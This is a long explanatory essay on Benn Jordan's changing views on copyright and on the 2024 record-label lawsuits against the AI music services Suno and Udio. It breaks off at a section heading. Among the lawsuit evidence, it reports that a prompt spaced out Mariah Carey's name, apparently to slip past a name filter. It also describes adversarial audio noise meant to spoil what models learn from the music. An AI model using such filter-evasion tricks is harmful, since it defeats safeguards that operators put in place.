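# Benn Jordan on copyright, fair use and the record-label lawsuits against Suno and Udio

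## Benn Jordan and copyright before the AI lawsuits

Benn Jordan (born 1979) is an American musician who has released records since the 1990s, most of them as The Flashbulb. He grew up in Chicago, runs his own label, Alphabasic, and composes for film, television and advertising. He also makes YouTube videos about music, audio technology and the music business. For much of his career he has criticised copyright law and the large record companies that enforce it. He now also argues that AI music companies such as Suno and Udio, whose services produce finished songs from text prompts, have taken musicians' recordings without consent or payment. In June 2024 the Universal, Sony and Warner record companies sued Suno and Udio over the same kind of copying, which put Jordan on the same side of a copyright dispute as the major labels after years of opposing them.

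Jordan left the label system early. According to *MBP #134 Benn Jordan*, a podcast listing on Chartable, he bought back the rights to his music from his labels, set up a non-profit publisher and advised Bandcamp, a store where musicians sell directly to listeners, before it opened.

### Giving an album away, 2008

The break began when Sublight Records, a small Canadian label that had released several Flashbulb albums, ran out of money and closed on 21 June 2007, just before Jordan's next record, *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*, was due. According to *conversations with benn jordan* (2008), an interview the music site Headphone Commute held the following winter, distributors bought Sublight's leftover stock at a steep discount, and the label's catalogue then appeared on iTunes, Apple's music store. Neither the label nor its musicians received anything from the sales. Jordan paid for lawyers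 himself and pursued Apple until it agreed to remove the whole catalogue. At the time of the interview, nobody had established who had put it on iTunes or who had collected the royalties.

Jordan released the new album, 31 tracks that had taken him more than two years, on Alphabasic. The same day, he uploaded it to file-sharing sites with a short note telling downloaders where they could send money if they wished. He reasoned that copies would circulate whatever he did. An artist who "seeded" an album first, by hosting the complete copy from which others download, could at least make sure that the copy was genuine and sounded right, and could include a message to listeners. The album became the most downloaded on many file-sharing networks.

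TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, ran the story on 6 February 2008 as "Pirated by iTunes, Artist Turns to BitTorrent" (BitTorrent is a file-sharing system). The headline makes the release look like revenge on Apple, but Headphone Commute reported that the two events were unrelated, while allowing that one could argue for a link. Jordan's own site described the release as a test of the music industry, seeking "a place where both the artists and the listeners are happy". He told TorrentFreak that he hoped to show labels and other artists that giving people what they want is good business. He also expected the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the big labels' trade body, to lose its hold over what people listen to.

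What Jordan did in 2008 was an unusual use of copyright, but it was legal. He owned every right in the album, and a copyright owner can charge for copies or give them away without anyone's permission.

### "At ransom", 2010

On Christmas Eve 2010, TorrentFreak published a long interview with Jordan titled "Music Is Better Off On BitTorrent, Than With Apple or Big Music". He discussed much more than his own record, calling file trading "just a peephole to a much larger picture". Copyright "in its current state", he said, "holds information at ransom for monetary value". He said it could stifle culture in music, and called it "a weapon of class warfare" in literature and education. The phrase "in its current state" leaves room for a different copyright law that he would accept, though he did not describe one in that passage.

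Readers quoted more of the interview in comments that someone copied into a blog post titled *why internet marketing* (2011). The post is a poor source, but several readers quoted the same sentences word for word, so the wording is probably accurate. In these passages Jordan worries about gatekeepers. He did not want a world in which nobody can read a book or hear an album because Amazon or iTunes won't carry it. He also did not want poor people to stay less educated than rich ones because of "the illusion created that information has a monetary value". He was relaxed about piracy of his own music. "Money is pretty insignificant in the face of immortality," he said, and wider piracy had also increased the number of people who bought CDs, donated or came to shows.

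One reader, who signed as Andy, disagreed, asking whether anyone present had actually tried to live off touring and insisting that musicians need sales. Simon, a working songwriter, replied that he made a comfortable living and that nobody would have heard him without the internet. The passages contain no sales figures, so Jordan's claim that piracy paid rests on his own experience. That experience was not typical, because he also had income from television and advertising. In 2008 he was working with Vapor Music Group, a Canadian agency that licenses music for film and TV. Such an agency can charge because broadcasters need the copyright owner's permission, so part of Jordan's income depended on the copyright law he was attacking.

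Jordan's complaint was about what copyright does to people and what it should be. In the surviving passages, he does not claim that the law at the time allowed listeners to share files, and a US court had recently ruled that it did not.

### Two copyrights, fair use and statutory damages

Record companies sued Joel Tenenbaum, a student, for sharing songs online. He argued that his file sharing was fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence. The court rejected this argument on 7 December 2009, according to Shades of Gray Law's *Another One Bites The Dust* (2010). The same article covers a ruling against a man named Fung, whose websites helped users find copyrighted files and drew 50 million visits from the United States in one month. Fung claimed the legal protection that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives internet services. The court held that this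 protection is for businesses acting in good faith, and that a business aimed at promoting infringement cannot use it.

A recorded song has two separate copyrights. The composition copyright covers the melody, harmony and words, and usually belongs to songwriters and their publishers. The sound recording copyright covers one recorded performance, and usually belongs to a label or, in a case like Jordan's, to the artist. A band that records its own version of someone else's song uses the composition but not the earlier recording. A producer who samples two seconds of drums from an old record may be using only the recording. The sound recording copyright covers only copying of the recorded sounds, so a musician who imitates those sounds from scratch does not infringe it, however close the imitation.

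Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act of 1976 for deciding whether a use is fair:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A reviewer who plays ten seconds of a song in order to criticise it has a better case than a shop that plays the same ten seconds in an advertisement.
- The nature of the copyrighted work. A song, being creative, gets stronger protection than a recording of someone reading out train times.
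- The amount taken in relation to the whole. Copying a full track counts against the user more than copying two bars, though two bars of the hook can still weigh heavily.
- The effect on the market for the work. A free copy of an album that listeners take instead of buying it does damage; a parody that no fan would accept as a substitute mostly does not.

Judges weigh the four factors together, case by case and without a formula, and the person who copied must prove the defence. "Fair" is a legal term here, so a use can qualify even if it seems unjust to musicians. A use can also fail the test even if the person who copied made no money from it.

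A copyright owner who wins may claim actual losses and the infringer's profits, or may instead choose statutory damages, which are set by law for each work infringed and require no proof of loss. They ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and a court may award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. In Tenenbaum's case the jury awarded $22,500 for each of 30 songs, a total of $675,000. The maximum would have been $4.5 million. The registration rule can be a problem for independent musicians, because statutory damages are available only for works that the owner registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which generally means before the infringement began or within three months of publication. A musician who registers too late has to prove what the copying cost them or what the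 infringer made from it.

### Voice-Swap and ArtyShield

In 2023 Jordan entered the licensed AI business with Voice-Swap, which sells voice conversion. A user uploads a vocal, picks a singer from the company's roster and downloads the same performance in that singer's voice. Each voice needs a model, which generates sound using patterns derived from recordings, known as training data. Voice-Swap gets those recordings from singers who have agreed to take part.

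Benn Jordan lists himself on his website as a cofounder of Voice-Swap. The company's *Meet Our Team* page gives that title to Dan Stein, who records as DJ Fresh, and Nico Pellerin, and names Jordan as creative director. The launch notice on the product directory Product Hunt, *voice-swap.ai*, also credits Stein and Pellerin. On 4 September 2023, Declan McGlynn, the company's director of communications, announced that Jordan had "joined the Voice-Swap team" in a post titled *Watch Benn Jordan's new video on AI and Voice-Swap*. The company's pages thus suggest that he was an early recruit, and the cofounder title comes from his own description. As part of joining, Jordan made a video about AI voices that featured Voice-Swap and other tools. His channel had 267,000 subscribers at the time.

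Voice-Swap's users pay a monthly or one-off fee for credits, which they spend on converting voices and separating finished recordings into their parts. Michael Pelczynski, the company's strategy chief, explained this in a March 2024 interview, *why voice swap wants to be an agency for artists ai voices* (2024), and said it had 140,000 users. Artists receive half of the subscription revenue, according to *Voice-Swap announces prestigious new team* (McGlynn, 2023). The company also hides a watermark in the audio so that it can trace any output to the user who made it.

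Voice-Swap (2025) gave more detail in slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. Singers grant the company the right to use their likeness and the training data, which in most cases they record from scratch. Pay depends on use. Releasing a song commercially with a featured artist's voice requires approval and a licence. Session singers work under a buyout licence, and users don't have to credit them. These terms are as the company describes them, and how much any one singer earns from the half share of subscriptions depends on how the company divides the money across the roster.

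In the same slides, the company called the singing voice intellectual property. That goes beyond US copyright, which covers a recording of a voice but not the way the voice sounds. Singers who want to stop an imitation usually have to rely on state laws on the use of a person's likeness. Voice-Swap's contracts therefore go further than copyright alone requires, and Jordan's business model doesn't show what the law already demands.

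In October 2025, Voice-Swap closed a funding round led by the investor Twin Path and said that it would spend part of the money on expanding its licensing (McGlynn, 2025, *Voice-Swap Secures Strategic Investment Led by Twin Path*). Jordan also lists himself as cofounder of ArtyShield, a company dating from 2024. It detects AI-made music and protects recordings from unauthorised training with adversarial noise, small changes to the audio that interfere with what a model can learn from it.

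Jordan therefore has money at stake when he argues that training should require consent. A ruling or statute requiring it would make licensed voices more valuable. As long as unlicensed training continues, musicians have a reason to buy protection against it.

### Sharing and "actual music theft"

Jordan's remarks from 2010 make it awkward to defend file sharing by listeners while objecting to copying by AI companies. If the monetary value of information is an illusion, an AI company might ask why it should pay for the recordings it trains its models on.

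Jordan's most relevant earlier statements date from about 2012, before Suno or Udio existed. A musician calling himself Inventor had taken the most popular track Jordan released as The Flashbulb, added birdsong and sold it as a remix in nearly every digital music store. TorrentFreak covered the dispute in an article that forum member VintageTorrie reposted as *Artist Can’t Get Pirated Music Off iTunes, Google and Microsoft Stores*. Jordan wrote to Inventor's label without success. He also sued Inventor and asked iTunes, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and several other stores to remove the track. The stores either did not respond or said they were working on it. Google had previously sent Jordan infringement warnings for posting the same song on YouTube. He proved that he owned it but received another notice a week later.

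Jordan, who had given his album away, was now relying on copyright in court. He told TorrentFreak that these companies would send a thousand attorneys after you "if you share music", but would not respond to a legal order about "actual music theft and piracy". His words support a distinction between people sharing music and a musician selling Jordan's track as a new product, through stores that kept taking a share of the sales.

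Jordan did not say exactly why he found the sale unacceptable. TorrentFreak wrote that he objects when other artists "rip off his music for profit", but that phrase is the site's. His own quoted remarks do focus on money. He said that when the stores sell his music, "they make money, and lots of it", yet they employed nobody an artist could contact. Inventor had also not asked permission, and Jordan did not say whether he would have objected to a free copy with the same birdsong.

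US copyright law does not draw the line between sharing and selling, as Jordan did. Tenenbaum was a listener sharing songs, and he still owed $675,000. Jordan's distinction is a view about fairness, and he made it about a seller whose product was very close to the original recording. An AI music generator also earns money from recordings that its makers did not ask to use, but it sells new audio. Jordan's 2012 comments apply better to the use of recordings without permission than to the sale of new audio.

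## The June 2024 lawsuits and Suno's fair-use defence

On 24 June 2024, companies from the Universal, Sony and Warner groups (the labels) filed two copyright suits. They sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts, where it is based, and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio, in a federal court in New York. The RIAA, which manages both cases, announced them in *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024). It said the labels wanted declarations that the services had infringed, injunctions against further infringement, and damages.

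Both suits are about the copying of recordings for training. In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Suno, the labels described training as a series of copies. By their account, the company downloads recordings in bulk, converts them to a common format, and cuts them into units that a computer uses to set the model's numerical parameters. Fine-tuning may require more copies. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their recordings, so the labels argued that Suno needed permission. They pleaded much of this "on information and belief", a phrase for facts that a party believes but cannot yet prove. They did not claim that Suno's songs infringe their copyrights, but reserved the right to do so if evidence showed that the songs contained pieces of actual recordings.

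The labels accused both companies of wilful infringement and asked for up to $150,000 per work. They attached a list of recordings to each complaint as a sample. Complete Music Update's *Suno and Udio's “lawless” behaviour cheapens human creativity* (2024) put the possible damages at more than $10 billion if the labels could prove that 70,000 recordings had been copied. The labels said they had registered every listed recording made since 1972 and filed the equivalent paperwork for older ones, which allowed them to claim statutory damages.

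### Inferring the training data from the songs

Neither company had published its training data. When the labels asked about it before suing, Suno called it "confidential business information" and Udio called it a trade secret. The labels therefore tested the services by entering the lyrics of a famous song with a description of its decade, genre and singer, then comparing the result with the original recording. Using the original lyrics made any similarity in melody or rhythm easier to hear.

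In their complaint against Udio, UMG Recordings (2024) and the other labels reported 12 outputs that resembled Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". For one of them, they entered Carey's lyrics and a prompt that began "m a r i a h c a r e y" and described a holiday song by a Grammy-winning American singer. The spaces were presumably meant to get the name past a filter. Another prompt in the complaint asked for an artist who "rhymes with Truce Stringbean". The labels transcribed the Carey output and the original song side by side and found the chords and melody virtually identical on every line except one. A 404 Media reporter who listened to the output also called it a "near identical clone" in *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued*.

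The prompt and lyrics contained no musical notes, and such a close match is unlikely to be chance, so the model almost certainly derived the tune from its training data. But the data didn't necessarily include Carey's own recording, because a cover version has the same tune.

Both companies made this objection in their formal answers to the complaints on 1 August 2024. The labels had obtained 29 Suno outputs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", and Suno (2024) replied that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of that song. It added that the similarities were largely in the composition, which belonged to two music publishers that were not suing. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) used Frank Sinatra's "My Way" to make the same argument.

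Cover versions are a less likely explanation for producer tags, the short sounds that producers put on records as signatures. According to UMG Recordings, a Suno song called "Rains of Castamere" opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, though the prompt had not mentioned him. Another Suno output began with an imitation of Jason Derulo singing his own name, as he does on his records. A musician covering a song has little reason to copy the original producer's tag, so the CashMoneyAP tag is good evidence that Suno trained on his productions, though it does not show which ones or whether the labels owned them.

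Suno also complained that the labels' prompts were unrepresentative and broke its terms of service. Unusual prompts may not show how often ordinary users get close copies, but they can still reveal what a model was trained on.

The labels quoted two YouTube critics of Udio, Anthony Fantano and the channel Sync My Music, but did not quote Jordan. Web searches found no comment by him from summer 2024 on the complaints or Suno's answer, though the searches did not cover his own videos and posts.

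### What Suno admitted

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, at first defended the service without discussing its training data. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*, he said it was "designed to generate completely new outputs, not to memorize and regurgitate pre-existing content".

Suno was much more open in its answer five weeks later. It said that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet", together with text descriptions, and that it had collected this data while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The files amounted to tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some the labels owned.

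Suno thus conceded the scale of the training, the general source of the files, and that they probably included the labels' music. It did not admit that it had copied any particular recording on the labels' list, that the labels owned those recordings, or that it had infringed copyright. It pleaded that it had an express or implied licence for the use, and that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the damages to $200 per work. The labels were asking for up to $150,000 per work.

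"Open" in Suno's sentence describes access, not permission, since a song that anyone can play for free on a website is still under copyright. The phrase about paywalls is Suno's own account of its conduct, and 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music* noted that Suno did not explain in its answer exactly how it had gathered the files. Universal and Sony later accused Suno of stream ripping from YouTube, and the Massachusetts court let that claim proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026).

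Udio used the same law firm and much of the same wording. It too admitted that its training data presumably included the labels' recordings, but it gave no figure and did not describe the data as "essentially all" music files on the open internet.

In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *As Suno and Udio admit training AI with unlicensed music, record industry*, the RIAA called the two answers a "major concession of facts they spent months trying to hide". It said the companies could have obtained consent, as many of their competitors had, and that there was "nothing fair about stealing an artist's life's work". The RIAA was right that the answers largely settled whether the companies had trained on the labels' music, but calling this "stealing" assumes the fair-use defence fails.

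The RIAA also disputed Suno's claim that people don't normally use artists' names as prompts. It pointed to a video in which a Suno co-founder used "Hendrix" as a prompt while demonstrating the service to investors. Suno had said its service was designed not to process requests naming an artist, but the labels' prompts included "jerry lee lewis" and "disco abba pop", with the names spelled normally.

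### How the defence works

Suno argued that its training copies were an intermediate step, needed so that a computer could analyse the recordings and never heard by users. It cited cases in which courts had allowed copying of this kind. Google had scanned entire books to build a search index, an image search engine had copied pictures to show thumbnails, and a plagiarism detector had copied student essays. None of these services produced new books, pictures or essays, so Suno also cited two cases in which the finished product competed with the original. The games company Accolade had copied Sega's code to make its own games for Sega's console, and Google had copied parts of Oracle's software to make a rival product.

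Those last two cases help Suno because they show that competition alone does not defeat fair use. But both concerned software, which is partly functional and gets weaker protection than music. Music Business Worldwide reported that the suits against Suno and Udio were believed to be the first by owners of recordings against AI developers, so Suno had no earlier ruling about copying songs to generate songs.

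Suno then said that its model takes statistical information about musical styles from the copies, such as how drumming differs between country and hip-hop. Nobody owns a style. Shulman made the same argument in a blog post that day, writing that "learning is not infringing" (quoted in Currier, 2024, *AI Startup Suno Claims “Fair Use” Copyright Doctrine Allows Training On Major*). The comparison with a human learner leaves out the copying that the labels were suing over. A guitarist can learn from the radio without copying the recording, but Suno had to copy the files. The labels' tests also suggest that the model retained more than style, including the melody of "Johnny B. Goode", which has an owner even though 1950s rock and roll as a style does not.

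Finally, Suno argued that the audio it generates is new and contains no snippets of existing recordings. It relied on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, under which a new recording does not infringe the copyright in an earlier one if it consists entirely of independently produced sounds, even if they "imitate or simulate" the original. Congress first adopted this rule in 1971, when it gave recordings federal copyright protection. According to Suno, the record industry wanted to stop people selling copied records, but many in the business feared lawsuits whenever one band sounded like another. The same rule allowed Taylor Swift to re-record her old albums while someone else owned the originals.

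Section 114(b) is a strong defence for a Suno song that merely sounds like an existing record. Suno and Udio argued that this was why the labels had not sued over the songs. The section does not protect the training copies, which reproduce the actual recordings. Suno needed it only to show that the copying led to a lawful product and was therefore more likely to be fair use.

Section 114(b) also does not limit composition copyright, so an output with Carey's melody might not infringe her recording but could still infringe the songwriters' rights. Suno cited no case applying the section to a computer model built from the recordings it can imitate, so it was also asking the court to extend the rule to a new situation.

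### The four factors

The labels went through the four fair-use factors in their complaint. In its answer, Suno mostly just denied the labels' arguments without going through the factors itself, but its general defence bears on each one.

The labels' argument about the purpose of the use relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair. UMG Recordings and the other labels pointed out that Suno charged up to $24 a month and advertised "radio-quality music", which people would listen to for the same reasons as any other music. Suno argued that it copied recordings to analyse them and build a tool for making new music. The outcome on this point depends on whether a judge considers only the analysis, which has a quite different purpose from entertainment,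 or the finished service, which sells songs and was built by copying them.

The nature of the work favours the labels because songs are creative. Suno could reply only that it was seeking the unprotected elements of style, but judges rarely decide a fair-use case on this factor.

On the amount taken, the labels argued that Suno must have copied at least the most important parts of their recordings, because it could recreate well-known hooks and choruses. Suno's later admission that it trained on music files strengthened this argument. But copying a whole work can still be fair use. Both sides cited the Google Books case, in which the court allowed Google to copy entire books because its search tool needed the full text and showed readers only short extracts. To rely on that reasoning, Suno would have to show that it needed complete recordings and that its users receive little or nothing of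 any one of them. The close copies in the labels' tests count against Suno on the second point.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about the effect on the market. The labels said a business wanting music could generate a sound-alike for almost nothing instead of licensing a recording. They also said unlicensed training would destroy the market for licences to train AI. And they feared the volume of generated music. UMG Recordings cited a report that Udio was producing 10 files a second, or 864,000 a day.

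Suno replied that the labels did not want competition. It compared them to musicians who opposed records in the 1930s and synthesizers in the 1960s. It also pleaded copyright misuse, a defence that prevents owners from enforcing a copyright while they are abusing it, for example to restrain competition. Suno alleged that the labels might have jointly refused to deal with AI music start-ups, but said the facts had not yet fully come to light.

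The labels' claim that they lose training-licence fees is partly circular, since they lose those fees only if the law requires AI companies to pay them. But a market for such licences did exist. Complete Music Update reported that Meta and Stability had licensed production music to train their models. The labels' argument about volume is harder to make if section 114(b) makes each generated song lawful, because they would then have to persuade a court that competition from lawful songs still counts as harm when unlicensed copying made those songs possible.

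Jonathan Larr, a music lawyer who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought Suno's case looked weak. But in MusicRadar's *It's awful, it's illegal, and it's bad for our society*, he said that he was biased because he works with artists, and that "fair use cases are hard to predict".

### Techdirt's case for the defence

Techdirt, a technology blog that often criticises copyright enforcement, sided against the labels two days after they sued. In *RIAA Of Six Years Ago Debunks RIAA Of Today’s AI Lawsuit Claims*, it argued that training is a form of reading, and so either does not involve copyright at all or is plainly fair use.

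Most of the Techdirt article used the RIAA's earlier arguments against it. After a court found that "Blurred Lines" infringed an older song, the RIAA had worried that judges might start to protect musical styles. In a brief filed about six years before the Suno and Udio suits, it told a court that new songs influenced by "unprotected, pre-existing thematic ideas" must be allowed. It also argued that where a composer had only selected and arranged common musical elements, another song should infringe only if it was virtually identical. Techdirt concluded that the RIAA had already explained why songs that merely resemble its members' recordings are lawful.

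The old brief helps Suno on the question of style, but it is less useful against the actual complaint, in which the labels used resemblance as evidence of copying during training. Techdirt anticipated this objection but again replied that training is "quintessential fair use", without discussing the individual factors. It also wrongly claimed that the labels had failed to identify the works copied, when they had attached lists of recordings to both complaints.

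Techdirt predicted that if the labels won, musicians would not get paid and would become more dependent on the companies that had long exploited them. It added that only the largest technology companies could afford to build models if training required licences.

Some groups representing independent musicians disagreed. The Music Workers Alliance supported the suits, complaining in the RIAA announcement that AI companies used its members' recordings to create sound-alikes that competed with them for work. The American Association of Independent Music, which represents independent labels, also supported the suits. But the labels that sued were claiming damages only for their own recordings, so independent musicians who own their rights, as Jordan does, would have to bring their own claims to recover anything.

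## What Jordan says AI music companies owe musicians

Since late 2024, Jordan has made his own complaints about AI music companies in YouTube videos and interviews. They concern whether musicians agreed to have their music used for training, were paid for it, and can find out that it happened.

On 11 December 2024 Jordan released a three-minute video titled "PSA - Musicians Are Being Misled Out Of Their AI Rights". In his description, reproduced in TheTVDB's online catalogue entry *PSA* (2025), he called it "probably the most important message" he had for artists that year. Neither the title nor the description identifies who was misleading musicians or which rights he meant. He could have meant copyright, a singer's control over their own voice, or contract terms. "Misled out of" fits a contract best, since people usually lose rights that way by signing something they have misunderstood.

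His next video, "Using AI To Detect AI Music" (5 January 2025), dealt partly with who earns money from generated songs. Jordan had collected 560 of the most popular songs made with Suno and found that all but 11 of them (98%) were earning money on streaming services, according to Music 3.0's *This Could Be The Algorithm That Frees Us From AI-Generated Music* (2025). People are most likely to release the most popular songs, so this figure probably overstates how much of Suno's total output reaches streaming services, but it shows that Suno's users sell songs on the same services as musicians. Jordan had also written software to detect generated songs, which he planned to offer first to distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' recordings to streaming services.

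By the time of his video "The Art Of Poison-Pilling Music Files" (13 April 2025), Jordan had turned to altering his audio files so that AI models learn badly from them. Free Media's *The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* (2025), an unsigned blog post about the video, quotes him as saying that "unethical generative AI companies have made artists feel incredibly powerless" and that this was about to change. He was offering musicians a way to act without waiting for a court, although he doesn't directly mention the weakness of legal remedies in the quoted remarks.

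According to the same post, Jordan still enjoyed making music but had "entirely stopped releasing it", and he was preparing a new album with altered tracks. By contrast, he had uploaded an album to file-sharing sites himself in 2008. CDM, a music technology site, saw a similar reversal across the music world, which in the early 2000s had worried about protecting music from "human fans". CDM also warned that the method needed high-end graphics processors and a lot of electricity, which put it out of reach for most musicians. Jordan said distributors could license the technology and apply it for them.

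### Consent and payment

Jordan's clearest remark on consent comes from MusicRadar's *It just seems dishonest it seems like theft*, a report on an investigation by The Atlantic. MusicRadar gives his name as "Benn Johnson" but quotes him directly. He said technology companies were "scraping my music without my consent, then generating shittier music with it", and that the results became associated with his name before the companies tried to resell them.

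The labels' suits concern only the first part of this complaint, the copying. Under section 114(b), new music that merely sounds like The Flashbulb does not infringe Jordan's recordings. The use of his name falls under trademark law and laws on people's likenesses. He mentioned none of these laws. He described conduct he considers unfair, and didn't say whether he thought all of it was illegal or wanted a new law against it.

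Jordan objects to how companies train their models, but he does not reject AI music itself. Says (2025) interviewed him for *AI doesn't exploit musicians, people do*, a Mixmag feature on artists and industry figures who think AI can be good for music if people use it properly. He gives Voice-Swap as an example of how to do this.

The best source for Jordan's views on payment is *How one musician fights back against AI training*, an interview for the American business radio programme Marketplace on 27 November 2025. Marketplace reported his view that AI music isn't much competition in quality, but that companies should still pay artists when they train on their work. He thinks people value music partly because of who made it. They look up a musician, he said, "because you are looking for that human element".

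Jordan says musicians deserve payment from AI music companies. His claim depends on the companies having used musicians' work to build a product. He has a low opinion of AI music, so the claim cannot depend on listeners preferring the generated version. In the published remarks, he does not argue that copyright law already entitles musicians to payment, and he does not propose a statute or a rate.

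That argument may be sound as a matter of fairness, but it would be risky in a fair-use case. The fourth factor is about harm to the market, and a defendant could quote a musician who says its songs are poor competition. Jordan's January 2025 research suggests a way around this problem. Streaming services generally divide royalties by each recording's share of plays, so a dull generated track playing in the background still reduces what everyone else earns. A court would have to decide whether this harm counts when the track doesn't copy anyone's recording.

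### "Gotten away with it"

Jordan told Marketplace what bothers him most: "Somehow with the AI industry, they've gotten away with it." He added that "that disparity" is what drives him. It is unclear from Marketplace's published text whom he was comparing AI companies with.

Jordan most likely meant ordinary people who copied music. Around 2012, he had complained that big companies pursued people who shared songs but ignored his own legal demands. Tenenbaum owed $22,500 for each song he had shared, while Suno had copied tens of millions of recordings and was still selling subscriptions. Jordan may instead have meant businesses that pay for their training data, such as Voice-Swap, which has to compete with companies that don't. The first reading fits his earlier remarks better, but it is still an inference.

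"Gotten away with it" implies that AI companies broke a rule that other people have to obey. No US court had yet decided whether Suno's or Udio's training was fair use, so the legal part of the accusation was unproven. Suno had not entirely escaped consequences, either. The labels had been suing it for 17 months, and Warner settled with it that same month, as The AI Musicpreneur (2026) noted. But a settlement with Warner does not pay musicians who own their recordings, and the complaint was largely accurate for musicians like Jordan.

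Web searches found no statement by Jordan clearly dated to 2026 on what AI companies owe musicians.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

Jordan's point about disclosure is known only from Free Media's summary of the April 2025 video. He reportedly said that when someone asks an AI company what data it used to train its base model, the company usually stays silent or evades the question, because an honest answer could expose it to billions of dollars in claims. The summary doesn't show him claiming that the law already requires companies to answer, or calling for a law that would.

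Suno had given a broad answer eight months earlier, in its reply to the labels' complaint. That admission makes it likely that Suno used The Flashbulb's albums, several of which have circulated freely for years. But it does not prove that Suno used any particular album, and a musician who sues has to identify the work the defendant copied.

Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reported that the lack of transparency has made it harder for artists to build a legal case. Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, has tried to help with AI Watchdog, a set of tools for searching AI training datasets. Artists including SZA have found their own work in those datasets. Reisner says the tools offer "some of the raw data", so a musician who finds nothing can't conclude that nobody copied their music. According to The AI Musicpreneur, Suno also asked the Massachusetts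 court to keep secret the number of audio files it had used.

Late disclosure can also cost an independent musician money because of the registration rule for statutory damages. A musician who learns in 2026 that a company copied an unregistered album in 2023 can still register it and sue, but only for an actual loss or the company's profits from that album. Either would be very difficult to prove for one album among tens of millions of recordings. So musicians outside the big labels may need disclosure before consent or payment, although Jordan says less about it.

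### The $1.5 trillion figure

Free Media puts Suno's potential damages in the labels' lawsuit at $1.5 trillion. The figure appears in the blogger's own words, not in a quotation, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Jordan.

The blog's figure of $1.5 trillion wrongly multiplies 10 million recordings by $150,000, the maximum award per recording for wilful infringement. Ten million is, if anything, a low estimate of how many recordings Suno copied, but a court can award statutory damages only for works in the suit. The first Suno suit covers about 560 recordings, so the most the labels could win there is $84 million, roughly 1/18,000 of the blog's figure.

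Suno would owe even $84 million only if the court found that it infringed every recording wilfully and awarded the maximum each time. At the $22,500 per song that the jury awarded in Tenenbaum's case, 560 recordings would cost Suno $12.6 million. If the court accepted Suno's plea that any infringement was innocent, it could award as little as $112,000.

This is why the two sides have fought so hard over the number of works. In 2026, Universal and Sony asked to add more than 61,000 recordings to their case against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. At the maximum rate, damages for those recordings would be about $9.2 billion. Suno opposed the request, citing Sony's parallel case against Udio. A New York judge had refused on 29 June to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to that case, which kept the number of works at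 333 and the maximum damages at about $50 million, instead of $4.6 billion.

In September 2026, Universal and Sony filed their second suit against Suno, over 60,202 more recordings. The most Suno could owe in the two suits combined is about $9.1 billion, well under 1% of $1.5 trillion. That would still be an enormous sum for Suno, and it would go to the companies that sued.

### Would stronger copyright help musicians?

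Some critics on the left think musicians who demand licences are helping the wrong people. In *Labor not property*, an essay for the left-wing publisher Verso, the Melbourne Law School scholars Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue that copyright mainly enriches labels and other intermediaries. They remember when musicians campaigned against corporate ownership of culture and the metal band Metallica, which fought file sharing, was on the other side. "Are we all just Metallica now?" they ask. The question applies to Jordan, who called copyright "a weapon of class warfare" in 2010.

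Parker and Goldenfein point out that copyright has always left musical style free for anyone to use, which allowed white rock musicians to profit from Black gospel and blues. They object to AI companies exploiting the same gap, but they fear that if the labels won, a right to payment for training would turn harmony, rhythm and genre into private property, owned by the labels rather than the communities that created them.

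This overstates the labels' claim, which is about copying particular recordings. If the labels won, anyone could still play in any style, or pay musicians to record new training data in that style. Parker and Goldenfein also accept the AI companies' account that their models do not imitate individual songs, although the labels got near copies in their tests. But an AI company needs a huge catalogue to cover most popular styles quickly, and a few companies control the largest ones. Owning the recordings could give them much of the practical power that Parker and Goldenfein fear, even if nobody legally owns a genre.

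Their argument about who gets paid is stronger. Nobody expects an AI company to negotiate with each musician separately, so labels and platforms would make the deals and decide how to share the money. Each obvious method has a problem:

- Paying by the number of recordings would reward a prolific imitator more than Joy Division, who made very few albums.
- Paying by share of streams would send around 36% of the money to the ten most-streamed artists in the world.
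- Paying according to what users generate might reward a well-known techno producer every time someone asks for minimal techno, but not the earlier musicians that producer learned from.

Parker and Goldenfein also doubt that licence fees could ever add up to much. An AI company has a business only if generated music costs less than the royalties it replaces, so the fees can't make up for what musicians lose. They would rather treat music-making as labour, with AI companies helping to fund a fixed basic income for artists through a public or collectively run body that bypasses the labels. They point to a similar idea in the Living Wage for Musicians bill, in which the United Musicians and Allied Workers propose a streaming royalty that platforms would pay directly to artists.

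Jordan shares their distrust of intermediaries, which goes back to his early years with labels and online stores. According to Free Media, in early 2024 the distributor TuneCore wrongly accused him of faking streams and removed his catalogue, and he lost 100,000 monthly listeners as a result before TuneCore restored most of the catalogue. In a podcast episode listed on Podfriend, he also discussed distributors' "zero tolerance" policies and how they affect musicians' careers.

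Jordan has nevertheless chosen licensing, which is easier to defend in his case because he owns his recordings, so a licence fee could reach him without passing through a label. Voice-Swap also avoids much of the problem of dividing payments, because each user picks a singer and the company can see whose voice earned the money. It is harder to link a finished song to the musicians behind it when the generator was trained on tens of millions of recordings. In his published remarks, Jordan does not explain how a company like Suno should divide its payments, which leaves Parker and Goldenfein's objection unanswered.

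### AI training clauses in contracts

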